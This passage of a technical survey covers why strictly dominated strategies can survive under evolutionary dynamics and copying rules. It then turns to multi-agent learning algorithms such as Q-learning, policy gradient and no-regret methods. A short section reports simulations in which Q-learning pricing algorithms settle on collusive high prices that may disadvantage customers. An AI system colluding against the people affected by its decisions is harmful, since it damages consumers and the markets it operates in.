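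If the dynamic treats strategies alike, strategies 3 and 4 become equally common and the earlier argument applies. But none of the four conditions requires equal treatment. Agents might be strongly biased against strategy 4 for reasons unrelated to its payoff, perhaps because they dislike its name. Hofbauer and Sandholm therefore show directly that the attractor contains no state at which strategy 4 is absent. They suppose that it does contain one, and derive a contradiction:

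1. Follow the path backwards in time from such a state. Because the dynamic is Lipschitz continuous, a positive share can shrink no faster than exponentially and cannot reach zero in finite time. Strategy 4 must therefore have been absent all along.
2. An attractor contains the whole past of each of its states. The backward path therefore stays between the cylinders, in the flat ring where x_4 = 0.
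3. The ring contains no rest points, so the backward path approaches a closed loop around the centre, and the attractor contains this loop as well.
4. The ring consists of three zones, in each of which a different one of strategies 1, 2 and 3 is a best response. Every zone reaches from the inner to the outer circle, so the loop has to cross all three.
5. In the zone where strategy 3 is a best response, its twin is too. Strategy 4 is unused there, so by innovation its share must rise. The path leaves the loop, which contradicts step 3.

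Since an attractor is a closed set, x_4 has a positive minimum on it. Lowering strategy 4's payoff by a small d makes the strategy strictly dominated but, as before, moves the attractor only slightly, so x_4 stays positive and strategy 4 survives.

The proof gives no lower limit on the surviving share without equal treatment, and a strong enough bias could make it tiny. With equal treatment, the share again exceeds one sixth infinitely often. Mertikopoulos and Viossat strengthened this result in a proof about copying rules by making the ring very small. With such a ring, strategy 4's share never falls far below one sixth when the twins have equal shares. For R = 0.05, its minimum on the old attractor is at least 14.6%. They also moved the centre of the ring towards the state where everyone plays strategy 3, which keeps the dominated share permanently close to one half.

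The theorem shows that each of these dynamics fails in some game, but not necessarily in every game where play cycles. The proof also works only for a sufficiently small d. How small depends on the dynamic, and the continuity argument doesn't give a threshold, so the proof doesn't settle whether a strategy with a serious disadvantage can survive. Hofbauer and Sandholm used simulations to study that question and found survival at margins that were not small compared with the payoffs in the game.

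They also asked which of the four conditions are necessary. Continuity cannot simply be dropped, because the best response dynamic meets the other three conditions and eliminates every strictly dominated strategy. They suspected that a weaker condition could replace innovation. They left open whether continuity and Nash stationarity alone would be enough if one could design a separate game for each dynamic.

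### Wouldn't agents notice?

Hofbauer and Sandholm don't expect even simple agents to use a strategy when they know another is always better, but they argue that agents may not know this. To recognise that a strategy is dominated, an agent has to compare it with another at every population state, and the agents in these models see only current payoffs. In a complicated game with many participants, real people may also see only these, and they are most likely to rely on rules of thumb in such games.

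Sandholm also points out in his survey that traditional game theory assumes players can compare entire payoff functions, which is demanding in a large game.

Some agents in the models do compare the two strategies directly. Under the Smith dynamic, a Twin user who compares it with Scissors may switch. But switching gains them only d, so they switch slowly, and they don't remember the comparison afterwards. When Paper becomes common again, a Paper user who left Twin for Scissors two cycles ago may go back to Twin, because it beats Paper.

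The reply is therefore convincing only if agents have short memories or see few payoffs. In the four-strategy games used in the proofs, an agent who recorded the payoffs of Scissors and Twin would soon notice the constant gap between them. An agent might never notice such a gap in a game with hundreds of strategies, noisy payoffs and few chances to observe two strategies under the same conditions. Hofbauer and Sandholm's reply concerns these larger games, although their proofs do not cover them.

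### Is the game contrived?

The hypnodisk game is artificial, and its payoffs are nonlinear in the shares, whereas they would be linear if agents met at random in pairs. Hofbauer and Sandholm point out that nonlinear payoffs are common in applications. In the standard model of road traffic, for example, the delay on a road rises faster and faster as more drivers use it. Hofbauer and Sandholm chose the hypnodisk game because every dynamic covered by the theorem cycles in it, so they did not have to construct a new game for each one.

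A much simpler game may be enough for a dominated strategy to survive under any single dynamic. Bad rock-paper-scissors with a feeble twin, which has linear payoffs, is enough for the BNN and Smith dynamics and their relatives. Mertikopoulos and Viossat also found survival in simulations of such a game under a copying rule. Their game against an alternating opponent is simpler still, because the population doesn't have to generate the cycle itself.

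Hofbauer and Sandholm considered using Hofbauer and Swinkels's four-strategy cycling game, which has linear payoffs. They expect a feeble twin to survive there too. But adding the twin as a fifth strategy would make the state space four-dimensional, where such results are very hard to prove even for a single known dynamic. The hypnodisk game with a twin has a three-dimensional state space.

They suggest more broadly that in any game where one of these dynamics fails to converge, one can add a dominated strategy that survives. They present this as a conclusion their analysis supports, not as a theorem. It is plausible when the added strategy is an exact or nearly exact copy of one the population keeps returning to. A dominated strategy that resembles no other, or that does well only at states the population rarely visits, would have less chance to regain the share of the population it loses.

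## How large can the disadvantage be, and can copying alone sustain it?

To find out how large the domination margin d can be, Hofbauer and Sandholm simulated bad rock-paper-scissors with a feeble twin of Scissors, where a win pays 1, a loss costs 2 and a tie pays nothing. They varied d and recorded how common Twin was over the population's cycle. The table gives the largest margin at which Twin's share keeps returning to each level:

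| Twin keeps returning to at least | BNN dynamic | Smith dynamic |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.19 | 0.47 |
| 1% | 0.22 | 0.66 |

At a margin of d = 0.66, anyone who uses Twin instead of Scissors always gives up two thirds of the value of a win. Under the BNN dynamic, Twin's share falls roughly linearly as d rises and is almost zero at d = 0.22. Under the Smith dynamic, it falls much more gradually.

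The two dynamics differ because BNN agents compare a strategy's payoff with the population average, while Smith agents compare it with the payoff of their own strategy. Suppose d is 0.5 and the population has 20% Rock, 50% Paper, 20% Scissors and 10% Twin. Scissors earns 0.1, Paper and Twin both earn −0.4, Rock earns −0.7, and the average payoff is −0.36.

- Under the BNN dynamic, nobody switches to Twin, because it earns less than the average. Its users keep leaving, so its share falls at a rate of 0.046.
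- Under the Smith dynamic, Rock users gain 0.3 by switching to Twin. They join it at a total rate of 0.06, while Twin users leave for Scissors at a rate of 0.05, so its share rises.

A strategy that is worse than average can therefore still attract the agents who are doing worst.

The margin also depends on the game. In Berger and Hofbauer's version, where a loss has a payoff of −3, the limit under the BNN dynamic was roughly twice as high.

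Twin's share is small when its disadvantage d is large, which limits how much it lowers the average payoff. Rock and Paper earn the same against Twin as against Scissors, so if all Twin users switched to Scissors, the average payoff would rise by exactly Twin's share times d. Under the Smith dynamic with d = 0.31, the increase is at most 0.1 × 0.31 = 0.031, or about 1% of the difference between a win and a loss. With d = 0.66, it is less than 0.007.

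### Agents who misjudge payoffs

The best response dynamic eliminates Twin however small d is, but only if agents can always tell which strategy is best. Hofbauer and Sandholm therefore also simulated the logit dynamic, in which an agent who reconsiders chooses strategy i with probability proportional to e^(F_i/η), where η is the noise level. Agents behave as if they added a random error with a standard deviation of about 1.28η to each payoff, then chose the strategy with the highest total.

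Under this rule every strategy always keeps some users, but a strategy that is much worse than the best one at all times keeps a negligible share. Twin does better because it is often nearly the best. It always earns d less than Scissors, so agents choose it e^(−d/η) times as often. Since users leave both strategies at the same rate, the ratio of their shares tends to the same number, whether or not play cycles. The table gives the number of Twin users for every 100 Scissors users in the long run, at the four noise levels in the simulations:

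| Noise η | Standard deviation of errors | d = 0.01 | d = 0.1 | d = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.013 | 37 | 0.005 | practically 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.064 | 82 | 14 | 0.2 |
| 0.10 | 0.13 | 90 | 37 | 5 |
| 0.20 | 0.26 | 95 | 61 | 22 |

Hofbauer and Sandholm found that when d and η are both very close to zero, Twin's share repeatedly comes close to 2/7. Scissors peaks at 4/7 on this game's Shapley triangle, and Scissors and Twin split that share almost evenly. When noise is low, Twin's peak drops quickly as d rises. More noise pulls the population towards equal shares, which lowers Twin's peak when d is small but lets Twin remain common at much larger values of d.

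A logit population therefore keeps a dominated strategy in substantial numbers only if the margin isn't much larger than the errors agents make. Under the Smith dynamic, Twin survives at a margin of 0.66 without any errors, since agents never switch to a strategy that currently earns less than their own.

### Agents who judge from small samples

People may also misjudge a strategy after trying it only a few times. Arigapudi, Heller and Milchtaich (2020), in *Instability of Defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma Under Best Experienced Payoff Dynamics*, studied agents who test every action k times, each time against a new opponent, and then adopt the action with the highest average payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. A player always gets a higher payoff by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both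 defect.

When agents test each action once, the population ends up defecting. Arigapudi and colleagues proved that when agents test each action at least twice and the gains from defecting aren't too large, the population settles from any mixed starting point at a state where between 28% and 50% cooperate.

The case of two tests shows why. Suppose mutual cooperation pays 10, mutual defection pays 0, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 12 while the cooperator gets −2. An agent then chooses to cooperate exactly when they met more cooperators while testing cooperation than while testing defection. If only a small share x of the population cooperates, the chance of meeting a cooperator in the two cooperation tests is about 2x. About twice as many agents therefore adopt cooperation as currently use it, and it spreads. As cooperators become more common, agents also meet them while testing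 defection, and growth stops at a share of 28%. If the gains from defecting are small enough to matter only when the two samples tie, the share approaches one half as the number of tests grows, because ties become rarer.

Cooperation, unlike Twin, survives here in a population whose shares have stopped changing. It also raises the population's average payoff, which is 2.8 at this state and would be 0 if everyone defected.

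### Why elimination by copying is fragile

The replicator dynamic eliminates a feeble twin at any margin, but this result is delicate because it depends on the dynamic keeping the ratio between exact twins constant. Lowering Twin's payoff by even a tiny d then makes the ratio fall steadily, since nothing else changes it.

Any change to the rule that pushes the ratio of exact twins towards 1 introduces such a force, and a small enough d cannot overcome it. Hofbauer and Sandholm therefore call the existing elimination results "knife-edge cases". They illustrate this with a rule that gives a weight of nine tenths to the replicator protocol and one tenth to the Smith protocol:

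ρ_ij = (0.9 x_j + 0.1) · max(0, F_j − F_i).

For exact twins, this gives

d/dt ln(x_T / x_S) = 0.1 · A · (1/x_T − 1/x_S),

where A is the total payoff that users of worse strategies would gain by switching to Scissors, Σ_j x_j max(0, F_S − F_j). Whenever A is positive, the rarer twin catches up.

In the example, a win has a payoff of 1 and a loss has a payoff of −1.1. Suppose 1% of the population plays Twin, 29% Scissors, 20% Rock and 50% Paper, and d is 0.05. The replicator part lowers the ratio of Twin to Scissors at a rate of 0.045, but the Smith part raises it at a rate of 2.65. At other points in the cycle, neither strategy is attractive and the ratio falls again, but only slowly. In the simulation, the population ends up on a cycle with slightly fewer Twin users than Scissors users.

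The mixture contains more innovation than you would expect from the weights. The Smith protocol gives each of the four strategies a weight of 1, so about 31% of the strategies that agents consider (0.4 out of 1.3) come from the list rather than from other people. But the general theorem covers any positive weight on the Smith protocol, if d is small enough for that weight.

### Choosing whom to copy

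In this mixture, some agents still find strategies without seeing anyone use them. Mertikopoulos and Viossat show that dominated strategies can survive even if agents only copy others.

Mertikopoulos and Viossat split copying into two steps. An agent first finds a candidate strategy and then decides whether to adopt it. The standard models assume that the agent meets one random person, so the chance that strategy j becomes the candidate equals its share, x_j. This makes the first step neutral between rare and common strategies. They regard this neutrality as a legacy of the replicator dynamic's origin in biology. If economists had started by asking how people choose whom to copy, they might well have arrived at rules without it.

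Under one such rule, an agent meets several others, lists the distinct strategies they use, and picks one from the list at random. If the agent meets one user of strategy 1, two of strategy 2 and two of strategy 3, each strategy has a one in three chance of becoming the candidate, even though only one of the five uses strategy 1.

This gives rare strategies an advantage if agents meet at least three people. Suppose 10% of a population uses one strategy and 90% uses another. An agent who meets three people has a 27% chance of seeing both strategies, in which case the agent picks each with equal probability. Including the 0.1% chance of meeting only users of the rare strategy, the rare strategy becomes the candidate 13.6% of the time. With 20 people, the figure is 44%. As the number of people grows, every agent's list becomes complete, and if agents adopt the candidate at a rate proportional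 to the payoff they would gain, the rule becomes the Smith dynamic. With one person, it is the replicator dynamic. Mertikopoulos and Viossat's preliminary simulations suggest that when agents meet only a few people, dominated strategies survive at smaller margins and shares than under the Smith dynamic.

Another rule is to look for someone who does something different. An agent who meets a person using the same strategy learns little, so they try again, up to m times. The chance that a user of i finds a user of j is then

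x_j (1 + x_i + x_i² + ... + x_i^(m−1)).

Suppose 80% of people use A, 20% use B, and everyone makes up to two tries to find a user of the other strategy. An A user succeeds with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36, up from 0.2 with a single try. A B user's probability rises from 0.8 to 0.96. The second try increases the chance of success by 80% for A users and 20% for B users, because an A user's first try is more likely to fail. This helps the rare strategy, since people consider switching when they find a user of the other strategy.

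### Two strategies are enough

If agents look only at the payoff of the person they meet, a dominated strategy can survive in a game with just two strategies and constant payoffs. Suppose A always pays 3 and B always pays 2, and that an agent adopts the candidate strategy with probability proportional to its payoff. With two tries and 20% of the population using B, the flows are:

- From A to B: 0.8 × 0.36 × 2 = 0.576
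- From B to A: 0.2 × 0.96 × 3 = 0.576

The two flows cancel, so B keeps its 20% share forever. With a single try, the flows would be 0.32 and 0.48, and B would die out, as the ratio argument implies.

For any payoffs u_A and u_B, the share of B with two tries settles at

(2u_B − u_A) / (u_A + u_B),

or at zero if this is negative. With up to m tries, B survives whenever it pays more than 1/m as much as A. The table also shows how much lower the average payoff is than if everyone used A:

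| B's payoff relative to A's | Share of B, two tries | Average payoff lost | Share of B, four tries | Average payoff lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 26% | 13% |
| 67% | 20% | 6.7% | 36% | 12% |
| 80% | 33% | 6.7% | 42% | 8.5% |

In the example with payoffs of 3 and 2, the average is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 2 = 2.8, which is 6.7% below 3. When B's payoff is 80% of A's, more people use B but each loses less, and the total loss is the same. With two tries, the loss is largest, at 7.2%, when B's payoff is about 73% of A's.

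These percentages depend on where zero lies on the payoff scale. If we add 10 to both payoffs, giving 13 for A and 12 for B, the gap is still 1 but B's share rises from 20% to 44%. Most models in game theory would treat the two games as identical. They differ under this rule because the chance of copying a strategy depends on its own payoff rather than on a comparison of payoffs, so a strategy with a payoff of 12 is almost as likely to be copied as one with 13. The percentages are therefore informative only if a payoff of zero means that nobody would copy the strategy.

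These resting states are also not Nash equilibria, because every B user could get a higher payoff by switching to A. The shares stay constant only because equal numbers of people switch in each direction. Some A users adopt B without noticing that it has a lower payoff than A. If nearly everyone starts with A, the population moves towards B and its average payoff falls, which cannot happen under a rule with positive correlation.

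If only 5% of agents make a second try, B survives only if it pays more than about 95% as much as A. If it pays 97% as much, it keeps a 19% share, which lowers the average payoff by about 0.6%. The elimination theorem fails as soon as any agents try twice, but in this game a slight change to the standard copying rule protects only those strategies that are slightly inferior.

### Following the majority

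Some copying rules favour common strategies instead. An agent might meet several others and consider switching to the strategy most of them use, or might keep their current strategy as long as at least one of those they meet uses it too. Under such rules, a dominated strategy can take over completely if it starts out common enough.

Suppose 60% of the population uses B and each agent follows the majority among three people. B is the candidate with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648, more than its share. If agents again adopt the candidate with probability proportional to its payoff, B gains users whenever its payoff is more than about 81% of A's, and its advantage increases as it spreads. If B's payoff is 90% of A's, B takes over the whole population when it starts above about 55% and dies out when it starts below that. When B takes over, everyone loses the full 10%, which is a larger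 loss than under the rules that favour rare strategies.

Mertikopoulos and Viossat note that researchers studying the evolution of cooperation, including Boyd and Richerson in the 1980s, had already found that conformity can preserve cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

### When copiers compare payoffs

With only two strategies, B survives because agents adopt strategies without checking whether they have higher payoffs. If agents copied only people who earn more than they do, nobody would move from A to B, and B would die out. In larger games, comparing payoffs does not guarantee that a dominated strategy dies out.

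Mertikopoulos and Viossat's main theorem covers copying rules that meet four conditions:

- The switching rates and the resulting dynamic change continuously with the population state, and the dynamic also changes continuously with payoffs.
- If payoffs stayed at their current levels, the average payoff would rise, unless all strategies in use already earn the same.
- At any interior state that is not a Nash equilibrium, each strategy is gaining users from others, losing users to others, or both.
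- If two strategies are exact twins, the rarer one grows at least as fast in percentage terms, and strictly faster whenever agents are joining the twins from other strategies (or, in another version, leaving them).

For any such rule, there is a four-strategy game in which one pure strategy strictly dominates another, yet from nearly all starting states the dominated strategy eventually keeps a share as close to one half as we like. Listing strategies and retrying both meet the theorem's conditions if agents then switch at a rate proportional to the payoff they would gain.

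If the last condition instead favours the more common twin, the dominated strategy can keep a share as close to 100% as we like, provided it starts out more common than the strategy that dominates it. The more common twin drives out the other and takes its place in the population's cycle.

Here too, a dominated strategy can survive only if play keeps moving. Like Hofbauer and Sandholm's proof, this one uses the hypnodisk game with a feeble twin, but it replaces their innovation condition with the advantage to rare or common strategies. This partly answers their question about whether innovation is necessary. An unused strategy never appears under these copying rules, but a rare one can grow fast enough to avoid disappearing.

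The theorem again applies only when the margin is small enough, so estimating the size of the effect requires simulations. With up to four tries and payoff comparisons, Mertikopoulos and Viossat found that the dominated strategy survived in the rock-paper-scissors game with payoffs of 0, −2 and 1 at margins of 0.04 and 0.08. They also simulated the three-strategy game against an opponent who alternates between L and R. The dominated strategy's share averaged about 20% at a margin of 0.05 and about 10% at a margin of 0.1. At the larger margin, the strategy is less common than under the Smith dynamic, but still common.

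Rules that favour common strategies were less reliable against the alternating opponent. In most simulations, either strategy 1 or the dominated strategy 3 initially took over. When strategy 3 did, strategy 1 died out, and strategy 2 then eliminated strategy 3 through payoff comparisons.

The theorem does not cover copying rules that change abruptly with payoffs, such as always adopting the best strategy among those met. *Ordinal Imitative Dynamics* concludes from its own copying rule that imitation alone can eliminate dominated strategies. This is true of some copying rules, but Mertikopoulos and Viossat's examples show that it is not true of all of them.

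### Changing what counts as success

A dominated strategy can also win under the unmodified replicator equation if something other than expected payoff drives growth. Ruiz-Serra, Ay and Harré (2026), in *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games*, study an agent who plans against an imagined opponent and treats each strategy as a hypothesis. A strategy's fitness is

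f_i = Σ_k A_ik ln y_k,

where A_ik is its payoff against the opponent's action k and y_k is the probability of that action. Expected payoff would use y_k itself instead of its logarithm.

The logarithm of a probability below 1 is negative, so higher payoffs lower a strategy's fitness. If one strategy strictly dominates all the others, the dynamic eliminates the dominant strategy from every interior starting point. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 5 for a lone defector and 0 for a lone cooperator, cooperation has the higher fitness at every interior state, by at least 1.91. The disadvantage has no upper limit in this model, and raising the payoffs to defection would make cooperation take over faster.

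This doesn't contradict the elimination theorem, which applies when the payoffs that define domination also determine growth. In the Bayesian model they don't, and the replicator equation still removes the strategy with the lower fitness. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn against treating the Bayesian model as better reasoning, because it also eliminates cooperation in games where cooperating is the dominant strategy.

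## Do the learning algorithms used in AI cycle or keep dominated actions?

Several standard learning algorithms follow the replicator dynamic, or something close to it, when they learn in small steps. They eliminate strictly dominated actions but often cycle. However, a basic form of Q-learning can play a strictly dominated action most of the time.

This setting usually has a few learners playing against one another instead of a population. x_i is the probability that a learner chooses action i, and the learner's policy is the full list of these probabilities.

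### From rewards to the replicator dynamic

Reinforcement learning is learning from rewards by trial and error. In one version of a model that Bush and Mosteller introduced in 1951, a learner who gets a good payoff from an action becomes more likely to repeat it. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and θ is a small step size. If the learner chooses action i, x_i rises by θF_i(1 − x_i). If the learner chooses another action j, x_i falls by θF_j x_i. Weighting each case by its probability gives an average change of

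θ x_i [(1 − x_i)F_i − Σ_{j≠i} x_j F_j] = θ x_i (F_i − F̄),

which is the replicator dynamic. If two equally likely actions pay 0.8 and 0.4 and θ is 0.1, the probability of the better one rises by 0.04 half the time and falls by 0.02 the other half, so it rises by 0.01 on average. Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics*, proved that a learning model of this type converges to the replicator dynamic in a continuous-time limit. The working-paper version gives the conditions the learning rule has to meet.

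Exponential weights, the algorithm that can become chaotic in the congestion game, also turns into the replicator dynamic as its steps shrink. It uses a rule called softmax to convert each action's total payoff, or score, into a probability. Each score rises at a rate equal to the action's current payoff, so the ratio argument applies. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm explain in *Learning in Games via Reinforcement and Regularization* that this method can work even if learners see only the payoff of the action they chose. The learners divide that payoff by the action's probability, so that a rarely chosen action counts for more when it is chosen.

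Many modern systems use a policy gradient instead, which moves the scores in the direction that raises expected payoff fastest. With a softmax policy, the score of action i then changes at the rate x_i(F_i − F̄). The extra factor x_i makes learning slower for rare actions, and it breaks the ratio argument. Suppose that A always pays 0.1 more than B, and that the current policy is:

| Action | Probability | Current payoff | Rate of change of score |
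|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 1.0 | 0.045 |
| B | 50% | 0.9 | 0.175 |
| C | 40% | 0 | −0.22 |

B gains on A although A strictly dominates it. If payoffs stay fixed, exact policy gradient still converges to A eventually. If they keep changing, the ratio argument no longer guarantees that B disappears, but a gain for B at one state doesn't prove that it survives. A variant called the natural policy gradient removes the extra factor and gives the replicator dynamic again.

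Q-learning keeps an estimate Q_i of what each action is worth and moves it towards the payoffs received. In the softmax version, the learner chooses i with probability proportional to e^(Q_i/T), where the temperature T controls how much the learner explores. If all estimates update at the same rate α, and the learner ignores future rounds,

d/dt ln(x_i/x_j) = α[(F_i − F_j)/T − ln(x_i/x_j)].

The first term is the replicator dynamic, and the second moves the two probabilities closer together. A strictly dominated action therefore ends up at most e^(−d/T) times as likely as the action that dominates it. The logit dynamic with noise T gives the same ratio.

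Deep learning breaks several assumptions behind these derivations. The equations describe tiny steps, averages over many payoffs, a single repeated decision and a separate score for each action. A deep learning system takes larger steps based on noisy samples, makes long sequences of decisions, and computes all its scores from the same network weights. The shared weights matter most for domination, because training that raises the score of a good action can also raise the scores of similar actions, including a slightly worse copy. The theorems below therefore apply to simplified versions of deep learning systems.

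### Q-learners that keep choosing a dominated action

In the most basic form of Q-learning, called ε-greedy, the learner picks the action with the highest estimate most of the time and a random action with probability ε. Only the estimate for the chosen action changes. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, studied two such learners in a prisoner's dilemma. Each starts with $2 and can invest it in a shared pool, which grows by a factor g between 1 and 2 and is then split equally. The payoffs are:

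| | Other invests | Other keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Invest (cooperate) | 2g | g |
| Keep (defect) | 2 + g | 2 |

Defecting always yields a payoff 2 − g higher than cooperating, so it is strictly dominant. But in simulations with ε = 0.1, the learners settled on defecting only when g was low. When g was high, they cooperated most of the time, with unpredictable spells of mutual defection.

To see why, take g = 1.8 and ignore the value of future rounds. While both learners cooperate, each earns 3.6, and an occasional random defection earns 3.8. Eventually one learner's estimate for defection exceeds its estimate for cooperation, and it switches to defection. The other soon switches too, and each earns 2. Because they defect in nearly every round, their estimates for defection fall quickly. They rarely try cooperation, so their estimates for it stay close to the 3.6 they earned when both cooperated,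 and they return to cooperating.

Banchio and Mantegazza derived a continuous-time approximation and solved it for two learners that start with identical estimates. Exploration rules out lasting cooperation only if

ε ≥ 1 − √((2 − g)/g).

Below that level, some starting estimates lead to defection and others to a state where both learners cooperate more than half the time. The table applies their formulas:

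| g | Advantage of defecting | Exploration that rules out cooperation | Time spent cooperating if ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.8 | 18% | 86% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 42% | 97% |
| 1.8 | 0.2 | 67% | 99% |

If the learners start with different estimates, the equations can be chaotic, but the estimates still hover around a similar point.

The trap disappears if both estimates update at the same speed. The gap between them then moves towards the current payoff difference, which is always 2 − g, so both learners end up preferring defection. Banchio and Mantegazza proved more generally that algorithms with uniform learning rates learn to play only undominated actions. But a learner needs a way to estimate what the action it didn't choose would have earned. A market designer can supply this information, and Banchio and Mantegazza worked out the minimum feedback needed.

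The mistake benefits both learners but may not benefit their customers. Banchio and Mantegazza use the same mechanism to explain simulations by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, in which pricing algorithms settled on high prices that were dominated, though not necessarily strictly dominated.

Q-learners can also cooperate without playing a dominated action. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) studies learners whose choices can depend on the previous round. They can learn a policy called Pavlov, which repeats an action after a good result and changes it after a bad one. Defecting against a partner who plays Pavlov can lower the next round's payoff, so cooperating is no longer dominated. Deep Q-learners also cooperated in experiments.

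### Regularised learning removes dominated actions

Exponential weights belongs to a larger family called follow-the-regularised-leader. These algorithms keep a total score y_i for every action and choose the policy that maximises

Σ_i x_i y_i − h(x),

where h is a penalty that is lowest for a spread-out policy. Without it, the learner would put everything on the current leader. The penalty Σ_i x_i ln x_i gives exponential weights and, in continuous time, the replicator dynamic. The penalty ½Σ_i x_i² gives a rule that can drop actions completely.

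Mertikopoulos and Sandholm proved that in continuous time, with exact payoffs, every algorithm in this family eliminates all strictly dominated strategies, including those dominated only by a mixture and those that become dominated after several rounds of deletion. A pure strategy dominated by another is eliminated because the gap between their scores grows by at least d per unit of time, and eventually no fixed penalty can offset it. For strategies dominated from the start, the proof works whatever the other players do.

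The penalty determines how quickly a dominated action disappears. Suppose two actions start out equally likely and one always has a payoff 0.1 lower. After ten units of time, exponential weights still chooses the worse action 27% of the time, while under the squared penalty its probability reaches exactly zero at that point.

Gibson (2013), in *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, proved that the kind of regret minimisation used in poker programs eventually stops playing any action that repeated deletion of strictly dominated actions would remove.

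Iteratively eliminating dominated actions can take a very long time. *Multi-Agent Learning for Iterative Dominance Elimination* (Wu, Xu and Yao, 2021) constructs a game in which two players each name a number from 1 to K. Player 1's number may be at most one above player 2's, and player 2's number may not exceed player 1's. A player who stays within the limit earns the number they named, and a player who breaks it loses c.

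For player 1, naming 2 is always allowed, so it dominates naming 1. Once player 1 has dropped 1, player 2 can safely name 2, and so on up to K. This takes 2K − 2 deletions and ends at the best outcome for both players.

Wu and colleagues proved that for a large enough c, and with learning rates that never increase, there is at least a one in four chance that one of the players essentially never names K in the first 3^(K−2) rounds. With 20 numbers, that is about 387 million rounds. This happens because each number looks good for a long time before it becomes dominated, so it builds up a high score. Each further deletion then takes time proportional to the number of rounds already played.

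Their remedy is to gradually forget old payoffs by giving a payoff from round s the weight (s/t)^β at round t, with β set close to the number of deletions. With ten numbers and β = 18, a payoff from halfway through the history gets about 1/260,000 of the newest one's weight. If all players use this rule, the number of rounds needed grows only polynomially. *Learning Rationalizable Equilibria in Multiplayer Games* (2022) points out that the rule doesn't guarantee low regret, so in games where several actions survive deletion, it may not find an equilibrium among them.

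### No regret, and nothing but dominated actions

A learner's regret for an action is how much more it would have earned on average by always choosing that action, with the others' play unchanged. No-regret learning brings every regret to zero or below in the long run. If all players learn this way, the frequencies of joint outcomes approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over outcomes from which no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action. A correlated equilibrium also requires that no player would gain by deviating after a mediator draws an outcome from the distribution and tells each player their own part of it.

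The weaker condition allows some odd behaviour. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk (2012), in *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play*, describe a coordination game in which two players choose A or B, and each action also has a copy that costs a little more. The table gives the row player's payoffs with a cost of 0.2, and the game is symmetric:

| | A | B | Costly A | Costly B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
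| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Costly A | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Costly B | −0.2 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.8 |

A strictly dominates Costly A, and B strictly dominates Costly B. If both players choose Costly A in one round and Costly B in the next, and keep alternating in step, each earns 0.8 per round. Always choosing A would earn 1 in half the rounds and 0 in the others, an average of 0.5, and always choosing B would do no better. Neither player therefore has any regret, although both use only strictly dominated actions. This remains true for any cost up to 0.5, half the value of coordinating.

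Regret doesn't reveal the problem because it compares actual play only with playing a single action throughout. Replacing Costly A with A each time it was played would gain 0.2. No swap regret is a stricter standard that accounts for such replacements. Meeting it leads to correlated equilibria, in which players never use strictly dominated actions.

Even this standard can be weak in practice. In Wu and colleagues' game with K = c = 10, a leading algorithm guarantees after 10^13 rounds that no such replacement would gain more than a billionth. They showed that players this close to correlated equilibrium may still never choose 10 and may earn only half of what they could.

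No-regret algorithms don't normally alternate between costly copies. A programmer could write one that follows this script and switches to exponential weights if the partner departs from it, but that would be a strange design. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk show that a large class of more natural no-regret rules drops dominated actions. Under these rules, a player who has actions with positive regret chooses only among them. If the player's largest regret is below d, each of these actions earns within d of the best reply to the opponent's average play. A strictly dominated action always falls short of the best reply by at least some fixed amount, so the player stops using it once the largest regret is below that amount.

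In two-player zero-sum games, no regret alone guarantees that the players' average play forms a Nash equilibrium. Let u be player 1's average payoff. Because player 1 has no regret, no fixed action would earn more than u against player 2's average play. Because player 2 has no regret, player 1's average play earns at least u against every action of player 2. The two averages are therefore best responses to each other, so they put no weight on dominated actions.

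*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the sets of Nash, correlated and coarse correlated equilibria are equal. That holds for each player's own frequencies but not for their joint play. In rock-paper-scissors, two players could avoid ties and play the other six outcomes equally often. Neither would have any regret, but their choices would be far from independent.

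### Why regularised learners keep circling

Policies may never settle even when their averages over time converge. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) proved in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* that in two-player zero-sum games with an equilibrium that uses every action, almost every path of follow-the-regularised-leader keeps returning arbitrarily close to its starting point. This holds even if the players use different penalties.

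Matching pennies with exponential weights shows how the proof works. Player 1 wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 otherwise. Let z_1 and z_2 be the amounts by which each player's score for heads exceeds the score for tails, and let x_1 and x_2 be their probabilities of choosing heads. Then

dz_1/dt = 2(2x_2 − 1) and dz_2/dt = −2(2x_1 − 1).

Each player's score difference changes at a rate that depends only on the other player. Each of these motions slides a small patch of starting points in the plane of z_1 and z_2 sideways like a pack of cards, which changes the patch's shape but not its area. The product x_1(1 − x_1)x_2(1 − x_2) also stays constant because the game is zero-sum, and this keeps the paths within a bounded region. By Poincaré's recurrence theorem, these two properties together mean that the flow must keep coming back close to where it has been.

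At the equilibrium the product is 0.0625. If player 1 starts at 80% heads and player 2 at 50%, the product is 0.04 and stays there. Each player's probability of heads then swings between 20% and 80% forever.

In a zero-sum game where no equilibrium uses every action, play moves towards the smallest set of actions that supports all the equilibria, and the learners drop all other actions for good. They then cycle among those that remain, settling only if there is a single equilibrium in pure strategies.

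Outside zero-sum games, Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2020) proved in *No-regret learning and mixed Nash equilibria* that only a strict equilibrium can be asymptotically stable, meaning that paths that start near it stay near it and converge to it. In a strict equilibrium, each player has a unique best response, so nobody randomises.

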